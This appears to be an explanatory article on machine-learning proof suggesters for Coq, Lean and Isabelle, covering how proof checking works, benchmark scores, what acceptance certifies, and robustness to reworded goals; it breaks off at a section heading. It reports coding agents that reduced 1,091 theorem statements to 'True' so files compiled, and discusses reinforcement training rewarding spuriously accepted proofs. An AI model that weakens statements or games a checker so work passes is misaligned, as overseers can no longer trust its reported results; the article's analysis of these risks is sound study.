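# How machine-learning proof suggesters for Coq, Lean and Isabelle can be made to fail, and what this means for trusting their proofs

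## How proof suggesters work and what the proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks each proof. Coq (now named Rocq), Lean and Isabelle are the best known. Mathematicians use them to check long or delicate arguments, and programmers use them to prove that software meets its specification. Writing such proofs is slow. *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues, 2020) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq, and that seL4, a small operating system with a machine-checked proof, took 22 person-years.

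A *proof suggester* is a learned model that proposes the next step of a proof or writes the whole proof. Suggesters are often wrong, but people use them on the argument that a bad suggestion is harmless because the proof assistant rejects it. The strength of this argument depends on exactly what the proof assistant checks.

### States, tactics and the kernel

A user states a theorem, and the proof assistant turns it into a *proof state*, which lists the goals still to prove and the hypotheses available for each. The user then types *tactics*, commands that transform the current goals, for example by rewriting with a known equation or by starting an induction. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

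*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) puts this into mathematical form. Let Ω be the set of all proof states, including an empty state ∅ (no goals left) and an error state ⊥. A tactic is a function from Ω to Ω. If L(T) is the state that Lean builds from the statement T, then a sequence of tactics t₁, …, tₖ proves T exactly when applying them in order takes L(T) to ∅. Many of these functions have no inverse. For example, a tactic can weaken the hypothesis x > 1 to x > 0, and no later tactic can recover x > 1 from x > 0 alone. A legal step can therefore turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, so a program that searches for proofs has to be able to backtrack.

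Tactics are ordinary programs, some of them long and complicated, and they have bugs. In Lean and Coq, tactics therefore only build a *proof term*, an expression in the underlying logic that spells out the whole argument. A small separate component, the *kernel*, checks that term against the rules of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions of Lean's logic. Isabelle gets a similar guarantee from a different design, inherited from an older system called LCF. The survey *Consult the Scholar* (Averill, 2026) explains that LCF's programming language lets only the primitive inference rules construct a theorem, so even the most complicated tactic has to use those rules.

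Everything around the kernel is the *front end*: the parser, the tactics, the error messages, and the elaborator, which fills in the types and arguments that the source text leaves out. The advantage of this design is that a mistake in a tactic should make a proof fail rather than get a false theorem accepted, provided the kernel has no faults.

All three systems also offer a *placeholder*, a marker that lets the author leave a gap in a proof and carry on. Lean and Isabelle have `sorry`, and Coq has `Admitted`. The exercises in Software Foundations' *Proof by Induction*, a textbook chapter for Coq, all end in `Admitted` until the student fills them in. Lean's front end turns `sorry` into an axiom named `sorryAx`, and Lean's documentation warns that this axiom can prove anything.

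### The same goal in Lean and in Coq

For natural numbers, n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n look equally trivial on paper. In a proof assistant, one can be proved with a single word and the other needs an induction, depending on how the library defines addition.

Every natural number is either zero or the successor of another number. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, defines addition by recursion on the second argument: m + 0 is m, and m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. For the goal n + 0 = n, the first equation applies directly. Lean computes the left side, gets n, and the tactic `rfl` ("both sides compute to the same thing") closes the goal. For 0 + n = n the computation gets stuck, because n is a variable and neither equation applies until it is known whether n is zero or a successor. The proof needs induction:

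```lean
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

After the line `induction n`, the proof state has two goals:

```
⊢ 0 + 0 = 0
n : Nat, ih : 0 + n = n  ⊢  0 + (n + 1) = n + 1
```

The symbol ⊢ separates the hypotheses from the goal, and `ih` is the induction hypothesis. The first goal holds by computation. In the second, one rewrite moves the successor outside the sum, and another uses `ih` to replace 0 + n with n.

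In Coq, by contrast, addition recurses on the first argument, as the definition in the Coq tutorial *More tactics* shows, so 0 + n = n holds by computation and n + 0 = n needs induction. *Software Foundations* shows that simplification leaves the goal n + 0 = n unchanged, and that splitting it into zero and successor cases proves only the zero case.

A suggester writes the tactics that a user would otherwise write. A *next-step suggester* receives the proof state, here `n : Nat ⊢ 0 + n = n`, and must output one tactic, `induction n`. It then receives the new state and continues. A *whole-proof generator* receives only the theorem statement and must output the entire script at once, including a name for an induction hypothesis it has never been shown. Either kind can easily go wrong by carrying over a pattern from Coq and answering `rfl`. The text of the goal doesn't reveal the mistake, because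 "+" looks the same in both systems. Lean reports an error and leaves the goal open, so the mistake wastes only a little computing time, and cases like this best support the argument that suggesters are harmless.

### Next-step prediction: Tactician, Proverbot9001 and PACT

The systems that follow, from 2020 and 2021, are history by now. They are still the clearest way to see the parts.

*Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) describes the predictor behind Tactician, which uses no neural network. While Coq runs existing human proofs, the system records each tactic together with the proof state in which it ran. It reduces each state to a set of features, which are the identifiers in it and the pairs of identifiers that sit next to each other in the syntax tree. The features include variable names, which some later encodings leave out.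 For a new state, the system looks up the most similar recorded states and proposes the tactics that people used there. One of its similarity measures is the Jaccard index, the number of features two states share divided by the number that occur in either.

In the example above, the goals n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n contain the same identifiers and the same adjacent pairs, so this recipe gives them a similarity of 1. The predictor should therefore rank the same tactics for both, even though one goal needs induction and the other follows by computation.

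Tactician can recover from a wrong prediction by searching. It tries a predicted tactic, predicts again from the resulting state, and works through the tree of possibilities this way. It explores the branch under the first-ranked tactic one layer deeper than the branch under the second, and so on down the list. If `reflexivity` fails, Coq returns an error and the search moves on to `induction`.

Blaauwbroek and colleagues tested this on the 10,416 lemmas of Coq's standard library, with 40 seconds per lemma. The top prediction matched the human's tactic 23.4% of the time when the system could learn from earlier steps of the same proof, and 17.7% when it could not. The best single configuration proved 34.0% of the lemmas, and all configurations together proved 39.3%. The best configuration used an approximate lookup that predicted about 15% worse than the exact ones but was much faster, so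 the search got deeper. When a reliable checker is readily available to reject wrong guesses, trying many mediocre guesses can prove more lemmas than trying a few good ones.

Combined with a tool named CoqHammer, the system reached 56.7%. *Hammers* are an older kind of proof automation, and the best known is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. When a user calls Sledgehammer on a goal, it picks facts from the library that look relevant, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, usually first-order logic, and sends the translation to external automatic provers such as E or Vampire. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer passes the facts used in that proof to a tactic inside Isabelle, typically `metis`, which searches for a proof again from this much shorter list, using Isabelle's own inference rules. A bug in Vampire or in the translation then leads to a failed search in Isabelle, not a false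 theorem. Isabelle's users were therefore relying on the harmlessness argument well before language models appeared.

Sledgehammer began using machine learning in its first step, choosing facts. Its MaSh component, from 2013, ranks library facts by what earlier proofs of similar goals used. Thor, a 2022 system, goes further by having a language model write the proof steps and call Sledgehammer where a step mostly needs the right facts.

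Proverbot9001, the system of Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, replaced the lookup with neural networks. One network scores tactic names based on the head symbol of the goal, the previous tactic, the hypothesis most similar to the goal, and how similar it is. Other networks score the possible arguments, which can be a token from the goal, a hypothesis or an earlier lemma. The system multiplies the tactic and argument scores, tries the best combinations in Coq, and searches depth-first, dropping any branch whose new state is at least as hard as one it has already reached. After training on 162 files of CompCert, it proved 97 of 501 theorems (19%) from 13 other files on its own, and 138 (28%) with the help of external solvers, which alone prove about 7%.

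When a suggester picks arguments from a list, the list may not contain the right one. For example, proving that some x satisfies x + 3 = 0 requires supplying −3. *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) avoids this limit with an 837-million-parameter language model for Lean 3. The model takes the printed proof state as input and writes the whole tactic as text, so it can produce any term.

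The trouble was data, since people have written few formal proofs. Han and colleagues' answer, PACT, squeezes more training material out of the proof terms that tactics leave behind. The model also learns to fill in a masked part of a proof term, to guess the next lemma, to name a theorem from its statement, and so on through nine such tasks. A best-first search keeps a queue of open states, asks the model for candidates at the most promising one, and adds to the queue whatever Lean runs without error. On 3,071 held-out theorems, the extra tasks raised the success rate from 32% to 48%. On theorems that entered Lean's mathematical library only after the team had collected its data, the rate was 37%. (None of these percentages ranks the systems against each other, since each comes from a different library.)

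### Whole proofs, with the checker as the source of reward

A whole-proof generator drops the search. It defines a probability p(t | T) for every possible script t, given the statement T, and samples from it. Olejniczak and colleagues define its *success rate* on T as

s(T) = Σₜ p(t | T) · 1[t(L(T)) = ∅]

where the sum runs over all scripts and the bracket counts 1 if the script takes the initial state to the empty one and 0 if not. In words, s(T) is the chance that one sampled attempt proves T. They also observe that next-step suggesters are harder to train, because training has to run over many steps, and that they often do worse than single-pass generators such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

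The small number of human proofs limits what a model can learn by imitating them, so developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training algorithm uses rewards to decide which ones to encourage. The generator samples a batch of scripts for a statement, and a *harness*, the program that feeds scripts to the proof assistant and records the results, runs each one. Accepted scripts get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, and the update makes the accepted scripts more probable. This training requires statements to prove but no human proofs.

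That reward is the bracket in the formula, so the expected reward on T is s(T). If no sample for a statement succeeds, the loop therefore learns nothing from that statement, however close some attempts came. The loop raises the rate at which the harness records scripts as accepted. A script recorded as accepted for a spurious reason earns the same reward as a valid proof, so training will produce more such scripts.

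The usual benchmark score is *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt independently solves a problem T with probability s(T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s(T))ᵏ. With s(T) = 0.05 and k = 32, this is 1 − 0.95³², or about 0.81. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so a generator can have a high pass@k even if most of its attempts fail.

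This is convenient, but it means pass@k can hide differences in s. Suppose one generator has s = 0.05 on every problem, and another has s = 1 on one problem in twenty and 0 on the rest. Both score 5% at k = 1, but at k = 32 the first scores 81% and the second still scores 5%. When the score is near 1, even a large drop in s barely changes it. If s drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of success within 32 attempts falls only from almost 1 to 0.999. s(T) is therefore a better measure of whether a suggester has become less reliable.

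### Agents, and the strongest systems of late 2026

The formula assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, but an agent submits a proof, reads the error message, searches the library for a lemma and tries again. For example, an agent that tries `rfl` on 0 + n = n in Lean gets an error and can switch to induction on the next turn. Epoch AI describes a typical set-up, a leaderboard for the benchmark ProofBench, where general-purpose models can search Lean's library Mathlib, run code and take up to 40 turns per problem. The problems are at advanced-undergraduate or graduate level, and there is no partial credit.

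Proof suggesters are no longer all specialised models. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on parts of two benchmarks, and the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall.

The public leaderboard lean-eval shows what the strongest provers can formalise. Its problems are meant to be hard but usually not open, preferably with a known informal proof, and Lean's introduction to the board says the hope was that public models could not solve most of them at launch. On 1 June 2026 ByteDance's Seed Prover was in first place with 45 problems solved. By September Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264, including Mostow rigidity, Milnor's exotic 7-sphere and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Wang and Zahl had proved on paper.

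The two counts don't give a clean growth rate, because the organisers keep adding problems. Participants also submit their own solutions, so the board does not compare systems at equal effort. Formalising a theorem that has a published proof is also a different task from finding one. Even so, a machine-written proof of Mostow rigidity is far more complex than a proof that 0 + n = n. Few people will read it line by line, so they increasingly rely on the proof assistant having accepted it.

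### What acceptance certifies

When a theorem goes through in Lean, the editor shows a blue double check mark. According to Lean's reference manual, this means that the front end has elaborated the statement, using the syntax and conventions that the file and its imports define, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of *that* elaborated statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms that they declare. The manual separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean", and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

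The kernel receives the front end's translation of what the user typed, not the text itself. It also accepts declared axioms without proof, and `sorry` becomes an axiom. A theorem whose own proof is complete therefore still gets the check mark if it relies on an earlier lemma that uses `sorry`. To find the gap, the user has to have Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on.

The kernel also doesn't check that a definition matches its intended meaning. Suppose addition is wrongly defined so that m + n is always m. `rfl` still proves n + 0 = n, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true under that definition, but the theorem is no longer about addition. Trying to prove 0 + n = n would expose the error, since that statement is now false for every n except zero, but someone would have to think of stating it.

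## What it means to defeat a proof suggester

People use the word "failure" both for a search that runs out of time on 0 + n = n and for a valid proof about a wrongly defined addition. A better suggester would fix the first problem but not the second, which it might make worse by proving more theorems about the wrong definition.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What the user sees | What has failed |
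|---|---|---|
| The suggester finds no proof of a provable goal | A time-out or a string of errors | The model, or the search around it |
| The proof assistant rejects a suggestion | An error message | The model, on this attempt |
| The kernel accepts a valid proof of a statement nobody intended | Success | The statement |
| The harness records a success, but the kernel never accepted a complete proof | Success | The harness, or the front end whose report it trusted |
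| The kernel accepts a false statement | Success | The checker |

Checkers routinely reject proofs, even from systems that eventually succeed. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests models on Verus, which checks Rust programs with an automatic solver and is not a proof assistant in the sense used here. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof at the first attempt on only 3% of the tasks. On the 460 tasks whose original proofs use helper lemmas, it eventually succeeded on 71% when given those lemmas.

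Small models also fail to prove most provable goals. *ProofCoop* (Kaufman, First and colleagues, 2026) combined five small neural networks in one search and ran it on 11,911 theorems from CoqGym, a benchmark drawn from open-source Coq projects. The combination proved 33.0% of them, and the best single network proved 21.8%. People had already proved these theorems, so a failed search is not evidence that a theorem is false.

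When the statement, the harness or the checker is at fault, the user sees a success, so someone has to look for the error. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed a group of coding agents that translated the compiler CompCert from Coq to Lean. The files compiled without errors, but the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, which can be proved in one step.

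It can also be unclear whether the harness or the proof assistant is at fault. In May 2025 Lean users discussed a suspect proof from a DeepSeek model (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Yury Kudryashov guessed that DeepSeek had never compiled the final proof normally in Lean, which would make it a harness failure. Jason Rute replied that the editor display, the normal build and a separate re-checking tool had all failed to catch the bug the model seemed to have found. If he was right, a more careful harness using those tools would have recorded the same false success.

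### Where the pressure comes from

How often each outcome occurs depends on what pushes the suggester towards it.

Proof suggesters usually fail without anyone trying to make them fail. One engineer writes b > a where the library's convention is a < b, and another states a lemma with its hypotheses in an unusual order. Libraries also change. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, a user study by Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), one participant complained that Mathlib seems to evolve faster than models can keep up. Such variation mostly makes suggesters miss provable goals, and rewording a goal without changing its meaning is enough to lower success rates.

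A person can also build hard or misleading inputs on purpose. Lean's manual distinguishes an honest proof attempt, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from a malicious one, which tries to trick the user or exploit the system. It recommends the strictest checks for proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. In February 2026, a Lean user had the impression that robustness against such inputs was not a priority for Lean's developers (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). He thought a good deal of work remained before anyone could pay bounties for proofs without a human reading the submitted code.

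Training can exert similar pressure without anyone intending harm. Suppose a harness records one sampled script in a million as accepted for a spurious reason. An engineer who asks for a few hundred proofs will almost certainly not see one. A training run of ten million samples will produce about ten and then reinforce them. This is a good reason to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, as the manual does.

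How often this happens in practice is less clear. In December 2025, Rute described misleading AI proofs as rare so far (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). He thought they could range from contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem to a real soundness bug.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes his main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are his own and, he hopes, random. A random error is unlikely to match a weakness in the checker, whereas training selects for AI outputs that do.

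### The argument that suggesters need not be robust

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof scripts one of the best applications for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. *Automation and Validation* (2025) gives the same answer to the question of who will watch Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT: Lean, Rocq and Isabelle will. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

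1. A rejected suggestion costs only time.
2. The statement proved is the one the user intended.
3. The kernel checked every proof that counts as accepted.
4. Whatever the kernel accepts follows from the axioms.

Premises 2 to 4 guarantee that an accepted proof establishes what the user wanted, as long as the axioms are sound. Premise 1 covers everything else. The argument is appealing because none of the four premises depends on how good the suggester is, so it would apply even to a program that typed tactics at random. It is therefore an argument about harm, and a suggester can satisfy every premise without ever proving anything.

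Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Premise 4 has the clearest test, since a single accepted proof of `False` that uses only the standard axioms would refute it, because every statement follows from `False`. (If the user had added a contradictory axiom, the fault would not be in the kernel.) Such proofs do occur. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted 9 open and 74 closed reports labelled "false" in the issue tracker of Agda, another proof assistant. Kleppmann rests his confidence on the checker being a small program that is itself verified, so the track record of real kernels matters a good deal to his argument.

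To refute premise 3, someone has to find a recorded success that fails a clean rebuild, or one that depends on a placeholder, as shown by Lean's list of its axioms. A program can do most of the checking.

Premise 2 is harder to test, because no program has access to what the user intended. Evidence has to come from a reader who compares the formal statement with its purpose, or from an example where the two differ. The 1,091 statements reduced to `True` already show that the premise does not always hold. How often the statement is wrong, and how easily people can find out, remain open questions. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, but he considers a specification far quicker to write than a proof, and the risk of losing something in translation manageable.

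Premise 1 is partly about computing time, which is easy to count. It is also about people, and for them it depends mostly on the word "only". The premise fails if bad suggestions lead engineers to give up on true theorems or persist with false ones. It also fails in practice if bad suggestions waste more time than good ones save.

### What bad suggestions cost an engineer

A single bad suggestion wastes a few keystrokes. Before coding agents became popular, Collins and colleagues had seven Lean users formalise six problems each, three with AI tools and three without. Access to the tools raised the probability of a correct formalisation by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Problems took an estimated 6.6 minutes longer with the tools, but the interval ran from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost, so the result is inconclusive on whether the tools saved time.

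One participant found dismissing broken proofs distracting. Another wrote that a plausible wrong answer is more frustrating than no answer. In a separate survey by the same team, 73.3% of respondents who sometimes or always used AI complained that it was unreliable. This mostly supports premise 1, since people who can judge a suggestion seem able to tolerate many bad ones. The exception is a participant with little experience of Lean or mathematics who left most of the work to AI and solved only one problem.

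### Why a failed search says little about the goal

When a search ends without a proof, the engineer has to decide whether the goal was too hard for the tool or is false as stated. Let p be the engineer's probability, before the search, that the goal is provable, and let q be the chance that the search succeeds on a provable goal. If the checker is sound, the search never succeeds on an unprovable one. By Bayes' rule,

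P(provable | no proof found) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If q = 0.33, the success rate that Kaufman and colleagues measured, an engineer who was 90% sure of the goal should still be 86% sure after the search fails, and one who was 50% sure should drop to 40%. If q were 0.95, the first engineer should drop to 31%. Failed searches therefore become more informative as suggesters improve, but only if the high success rate holds for goals like the one at hand, which a benchmark average doesn't guarantee.

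*Proofster*, a 2023 paper by Agrawal, First and colleagues, presents a web tool built on Proverbot9001 and gives an example of a true theorem that the tool's search missed. The theorem says that if a property P holds for each pair of corresponding elements in the lists a₁ and b₁, and likewise in a₂ and b₂, then it also holds for each pair after a₂ is appended to a₁ and b₂ to b₁. The search tried several inductions on the lists and failed. Proofster displays the search tree, so a developer could see that the search had not tried induction on the relation between the lists, which a bare report of failure would not have shown. With that one tactic as a hint, the tool finished the proof.

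False goals are also common. Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025), in *QED in Context*, watched 30 Rocq and Lean users at their own work for about an hour each. Fourteen realised mid-proof that they had to revise the statement. For two, a base case simplified to the goal `False`, which made the mistake obvious. A third noticed that a relation in the hypotheses did not match the one in the goal, and spent the next thirty minutes rewriting the lemma. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, cite an earlier month-long study of Coq users in which more than 75% of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications.

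These users discovered their mistakes by looking at proof states. An engineer who gives the goal to a suggester and gets back a time-out sees none of those states, and so misses the clue. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, people trying to prove a false theorem may blame their own shortcomings when they fail. If they use a suggester, they can blame the tool instead and go on believing the theorem.

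A partly accepted proof can mislead too. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major problem because Lean accepted his proof apart from a few errors. He had made bets, and their deadline passed without a finished proof. According to the post, a programmer can often fix a bug by changing what the program does, but a proof must still establish the same theorem, so the last few errors may mean that the theorem is false. The post describes this as lore among proof engineers, for which nobody has hard data.

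### Long searches and earlier choices

The same post describes a user of Aristotle, an AI prover, who had put a theorem in a block that lets several theorems refer to one another, and later realised that this made the proof needlessly difficult. A person could have restructured the file, but Aristotle left it as it was and spent more than 24 hours on what the user called an "almost hopeless" proof.

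*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how an engineer at Galois, a formal verification company, set out in 2025 to formalise in Lean a 2009 paper he had co-written on reasoning about concurrent programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote nearly all the Lean while he acted as project manager. By about halfway through the plan, they had 2,535 lines, of which 1,232 were proof. The result surprised him because the models he had tried before, all built to prove single theorems, had not helped.

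He still thinks the work went far more slowly than it would have by hand. Each request took 5 to 10 minutes, which was too short a wait to start on something else. The agent's first try usually went in the right direction but needed another round or two. It fairly often got stuck on an error and kept trying much the same thing, especially after a change to one of the theory's core types. Lean rejected the bad suggestions, as premise 1 assumes, but they still took up the engineer's time.

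The rarest mistakes delayed the engineer most, and Lean accepted them. Now and then the agent misunderstood a concept in a way that still compiled. It wrote the misunderstanding into comments, relied on those comments in later steps, and spread the error through many changes before he noticed. These few cases took so long to untangle that he blames them for the project's slowness. Premise 1 does not cover them, because it concerns only rejected suggestions. Much of the code consisted of definitions, which only a careful audit could confirm were right, so he trusted the result less than he would have trusted an expert's.

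Human proof engineers also make bad early choices. The same engineer describes finding that a theorem was false because of the data type he had chosen, so he had to switch to another type and rewrite several definitions and proofs. The agent did the refactoring under close supervision, after one failed approach.

His comparison with working by hand is one person's impression, and agents have improved since. *MerLean* (2026) cites a project by Xu and Odersky in which agents completed 87% of 189 proof tasks in a Lean development of more than 14,000 lines. People supplied the definitions, theorems and proof strategies. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), agents turned a human-written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139 in model usage. They needed help with the proof engineering itself only for proof methods that never terminate, where the agent had misread Isabelle's responses. A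 proof that an AI had drafted on paper took more human feedback and more rounds of review.

In the translation of CompCert, only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents supplied technical direction. Getting Lean to accept the proofs no longer took much human expertise, but the definitions and statements still needed checking. Wang and colleagues point out that a mistake in a shared definition spreads into the work of every agent that builds on it, so running agents in parallel multiplies errors as well as progress. They put the definitions through 11 broad rounds of review, but later proof work still exposed defects that the reviews had missed.

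## Sensitivity to equivalent statements of the same goal

How much an engineer can learn from a failed search depends on whether the suggester's benchmark success rate applies to the goal at hand. Benchmarks usually measure that rate on one wording of each problem. If rewording a problem slightly can change the rate a lot, a true theorem may look doubtful only because someone wrote b > a where the library has a < b.

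Olejniczak and colleagues give examples of theorems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open whole-proof generator, proves on nearly every attempt in one form and almost never in another. The differences between forms are minor, such as the order of arguments or the notation. These examples are hand-picked extremes, so they don't show how often wording matters. Measuring that requires defining what a suggester should do with two equivalent statements.

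### Success invariance and proof equivariance

A suggester has *success invariance* if it proves equivalent statements T and T′ with equal probability, written s(T) = s(T′). Olejniczak and colleagues call T and T′ equivalent if one sequence of tactics turns the proof state L(T) into L(T′) and another turns L(T′) back into L(T). For example, b > a and a < b are equivalent because each can be rewritten as the other.

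Olejniczak and colleagues model statements and tactics with a *category*, a collection of objects joined by arrows that can be chained together and may run in only one direction. The objects are statements and the arrows are sequences of tactics. Machine-learning researchers usually describe symmetries with a *group*, a set of transformations that each have an inverse. Rotations of a photograph form a group, and a program that recognises cats should give the same answer however the photograph is turned. But many tactics, like the step from x > 1 to x > 0, have no inverse, and success rates shouldn't be equal before and after such a step. For example, x > 1 implies x² > x, but x > 0 doesn't (x = ½ is a counterexample). A suggester can't prove the false implication, so its success rates on the two could be equal only if it always failed on the true one.

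Their other requirement, *proof equivariance*, concerns the proofs a suggester writes, and it applies along one-way arrows too. Suppose a tactic t turns T into T′. Any proof t′ of T′ then becomes a proof of T if t is put in front of it. A suggester is equivariant if, among the scripts it writes for T that begin with t, the continuations have the same probabilities as the scripts it writes for T′:

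p(t′ | T′) = p(t followed by t′ | T) / p(any script that starts with t | T)

For example, if 20% of the scripts for T start with t, and 5% of all the scripts for T consist of t followed by t′, then the suggester must write t′ for T′ in 25% of its attempts.

Success invariance is too strong a requirement if taken literally. Lean's `suffices` tactic can replace a goal with any other statement, as long as the user proves the old goal from the new one. This is always possible if the old goal is provable. Any two provable theorems therefore count as equivalent when all tactics are allowed, and a perfectly invariant suggester would have to prove the hardest theorem in Mathlib as often as it proves 1 + 1 = 2. The framework lets researchers avoid this problem by restricting the permitted tactics, but someone then has to judge which rewrites are minor. Much of the disagreement about the experiments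 is about that judgement.

### What next-step suggesters get for free

A next-step suggester is equivariant by construction if it chooses each tactic from the current proof state alone and never backtracks. If m(tᵢ | state) is the probability that it picks tactic tᵢ in a given state, the probability of a whole script is the product of these factors, one for each step. Once the suggester has applied t to T, it is in the state L(T′), just as if the user had started from T′. All later factors are the same in both cases, so dividing the script's probability by that of the first step gives the probability of t′ as a proof of T′.

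Proverbot9001 takes the previous tactic as an input along with the proof state, so it can suggest different tactics for the same state depending on how the proof reached it.

Equivariance also doesn't guarantee equal success rates. It only implies

s(T) ≥ p(first step is t | T) · s(T′)

If the suggester proves T′ in 90% of attempts but rewrites T as T′ in only 2%, it might prove T in as few as 1.8% of attempts. It can finish the proof from a < b and still fail on b > a because it doesn't suggest rewriting b > a as a < b.

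A next-step suggester is certain to have the same success rate on two texts that produce the same initial state, because it receives identical input. For example, a user can write `Real.pi` or π in a Lean file, and Lean translates both into the same internal expression. A whole-proof generator, however, receives two different texts.

Practical next-step systems combine the model with a search, and a limited search budget breaks equivariance. Suppose the system may expand 100 states. If the user states T′ directly, all 100 expansions go to T′ and its descendants. If the user states T, T′ is one of many states in the queue, and the search may reach it late or queue it and never expand it. Two texts with the same initial state still have the same success rate, because both searches start from that state.

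Whole-proof generators have neither property. They compute p(t | T) from the text of T, and nothing in their design links the distributions for different texts, so any consistency has to come from training. Olejniczak and colleagues think building equivariance into these models would take severe changes to their architecture, so they measure success invariance instead.

### Rewriting a standard benchmark

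The usual benchmark for such models is miniF2F, a set of 488 formally stated competition problems split evenly into validation and test sets. To build miniF2F-rw, Olejniczak and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to write 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem. They asked for simple changes, such as a = b to b = a or x² to x · x, and less trivial ones, such as turning a statement about divisibility into one about remainders. In one original problem, S is the set of positive whole numbers x with x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and the goal is to prove that S has 2 elements. A rewrite uses (x + 2)² < 20 instead and swaps the two sides of the final equation.

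This produced over 7,500 candidates. The team checked them by hand and discarded rewrites that made a problem trivial or needlessly complicated, for instance by replacing 1 with the factorial of 0. Each remaining rewrite needed a Lean proof that it was equivalent to the original. The original follows from the rewrite if the original hypotheses imply each rewritten hypothesis and the rewritten goal implies the original goal. The other direction works the same way. A fixed list of standard tactics proved many of these implications. Where the tactics failed, the team gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 up to eight attempts, which was enough in most cases. The final benchmark has 5,726 statements.

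The certificates ensure that no rewrite has accidentally become false. They also make the benchmark somewhat easier, since it mostly contains rewrites that standard tactics or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could prove equivalent to the original.

The team tested three whole-proof generators that write proofs directly, and three models in a reasoning mode, which first work through the problem at length. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appears in both groups because it has both modes. The table gives pass@8 as a percentage, where all eight attempts use either the original statement or one randomly chosen rewrite.

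| Model | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, reasoning | 81.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, reasoning | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, reasoning | 73.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 66.5 |

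Every model does worse on the rewrites, but the average losses are modest, at 1.6 to 7.3 points, partly because pass@8 hides changes in s. Pass@1, the average of s over the problems, is available for the reasoning models. Their losses are 2.8 to 4.7 points at pass@1 and only 0.6 to 2.0 points at pass@32. Averaging also lets gains on some problems cancel losses on others. Olejniczak and colleagues found problems where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 attempts at a rewrite.

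### Why the validation problems suffer more

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B loses 7.3 points on the validation problems but only 2.0 on the test problems. Developers use a validation set to choose among versions of a model and are supposed to keep the test set for the final score. Olejniczak and colleagues conclude that the model depends on surface patterns it picked up during this selection.

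The reasoning mode offers some further evidence for this. Reasoning raises the model's score by 9.3 points on the original test problems but doesn't help on the original validation problems (78.1 with reasoning, 78.4 without). When the validation problems are rewritten, reasoning raises the score by 4.8 points. One would expect this if the model knew the original validation problems well enough to write proofs without working anything out, and lost part of that advantage when the wording changed. The evidence is indirect, since the two halves of miniF2F may also differ in other ways.

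The comparison also suggests that awkward wording does not explain the direct mode's whole loss. The rewrites may be harder, because competition problems come in a conventional form and a version with x · x · x in place of x³ may need an extra step to simplify. But the team used the same procedure for both halves. If wording were the only cause, the direct mode should lose about as much on one half as on the other, as the reasoning mode does (2.2 points on validation and 2.5 on test). A reasonable guess is that awkwardness accounts for about 2 points of the loss and familiarity with the original text for the other 5.

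In about a fifth of the rewrites, GPT-5.4 also renamed the variables and hypotheses. Olejniczak and colleagues don't report results for these rewrites separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much names matter. That question needs experiments with obfuscated identifiers. Models can also be sensitive to wording before there is any formal statement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) examines what happens when someone rewords an informal proof before a model translates it into Lean.

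### Larger changes: the Ineq-Comp inequalities

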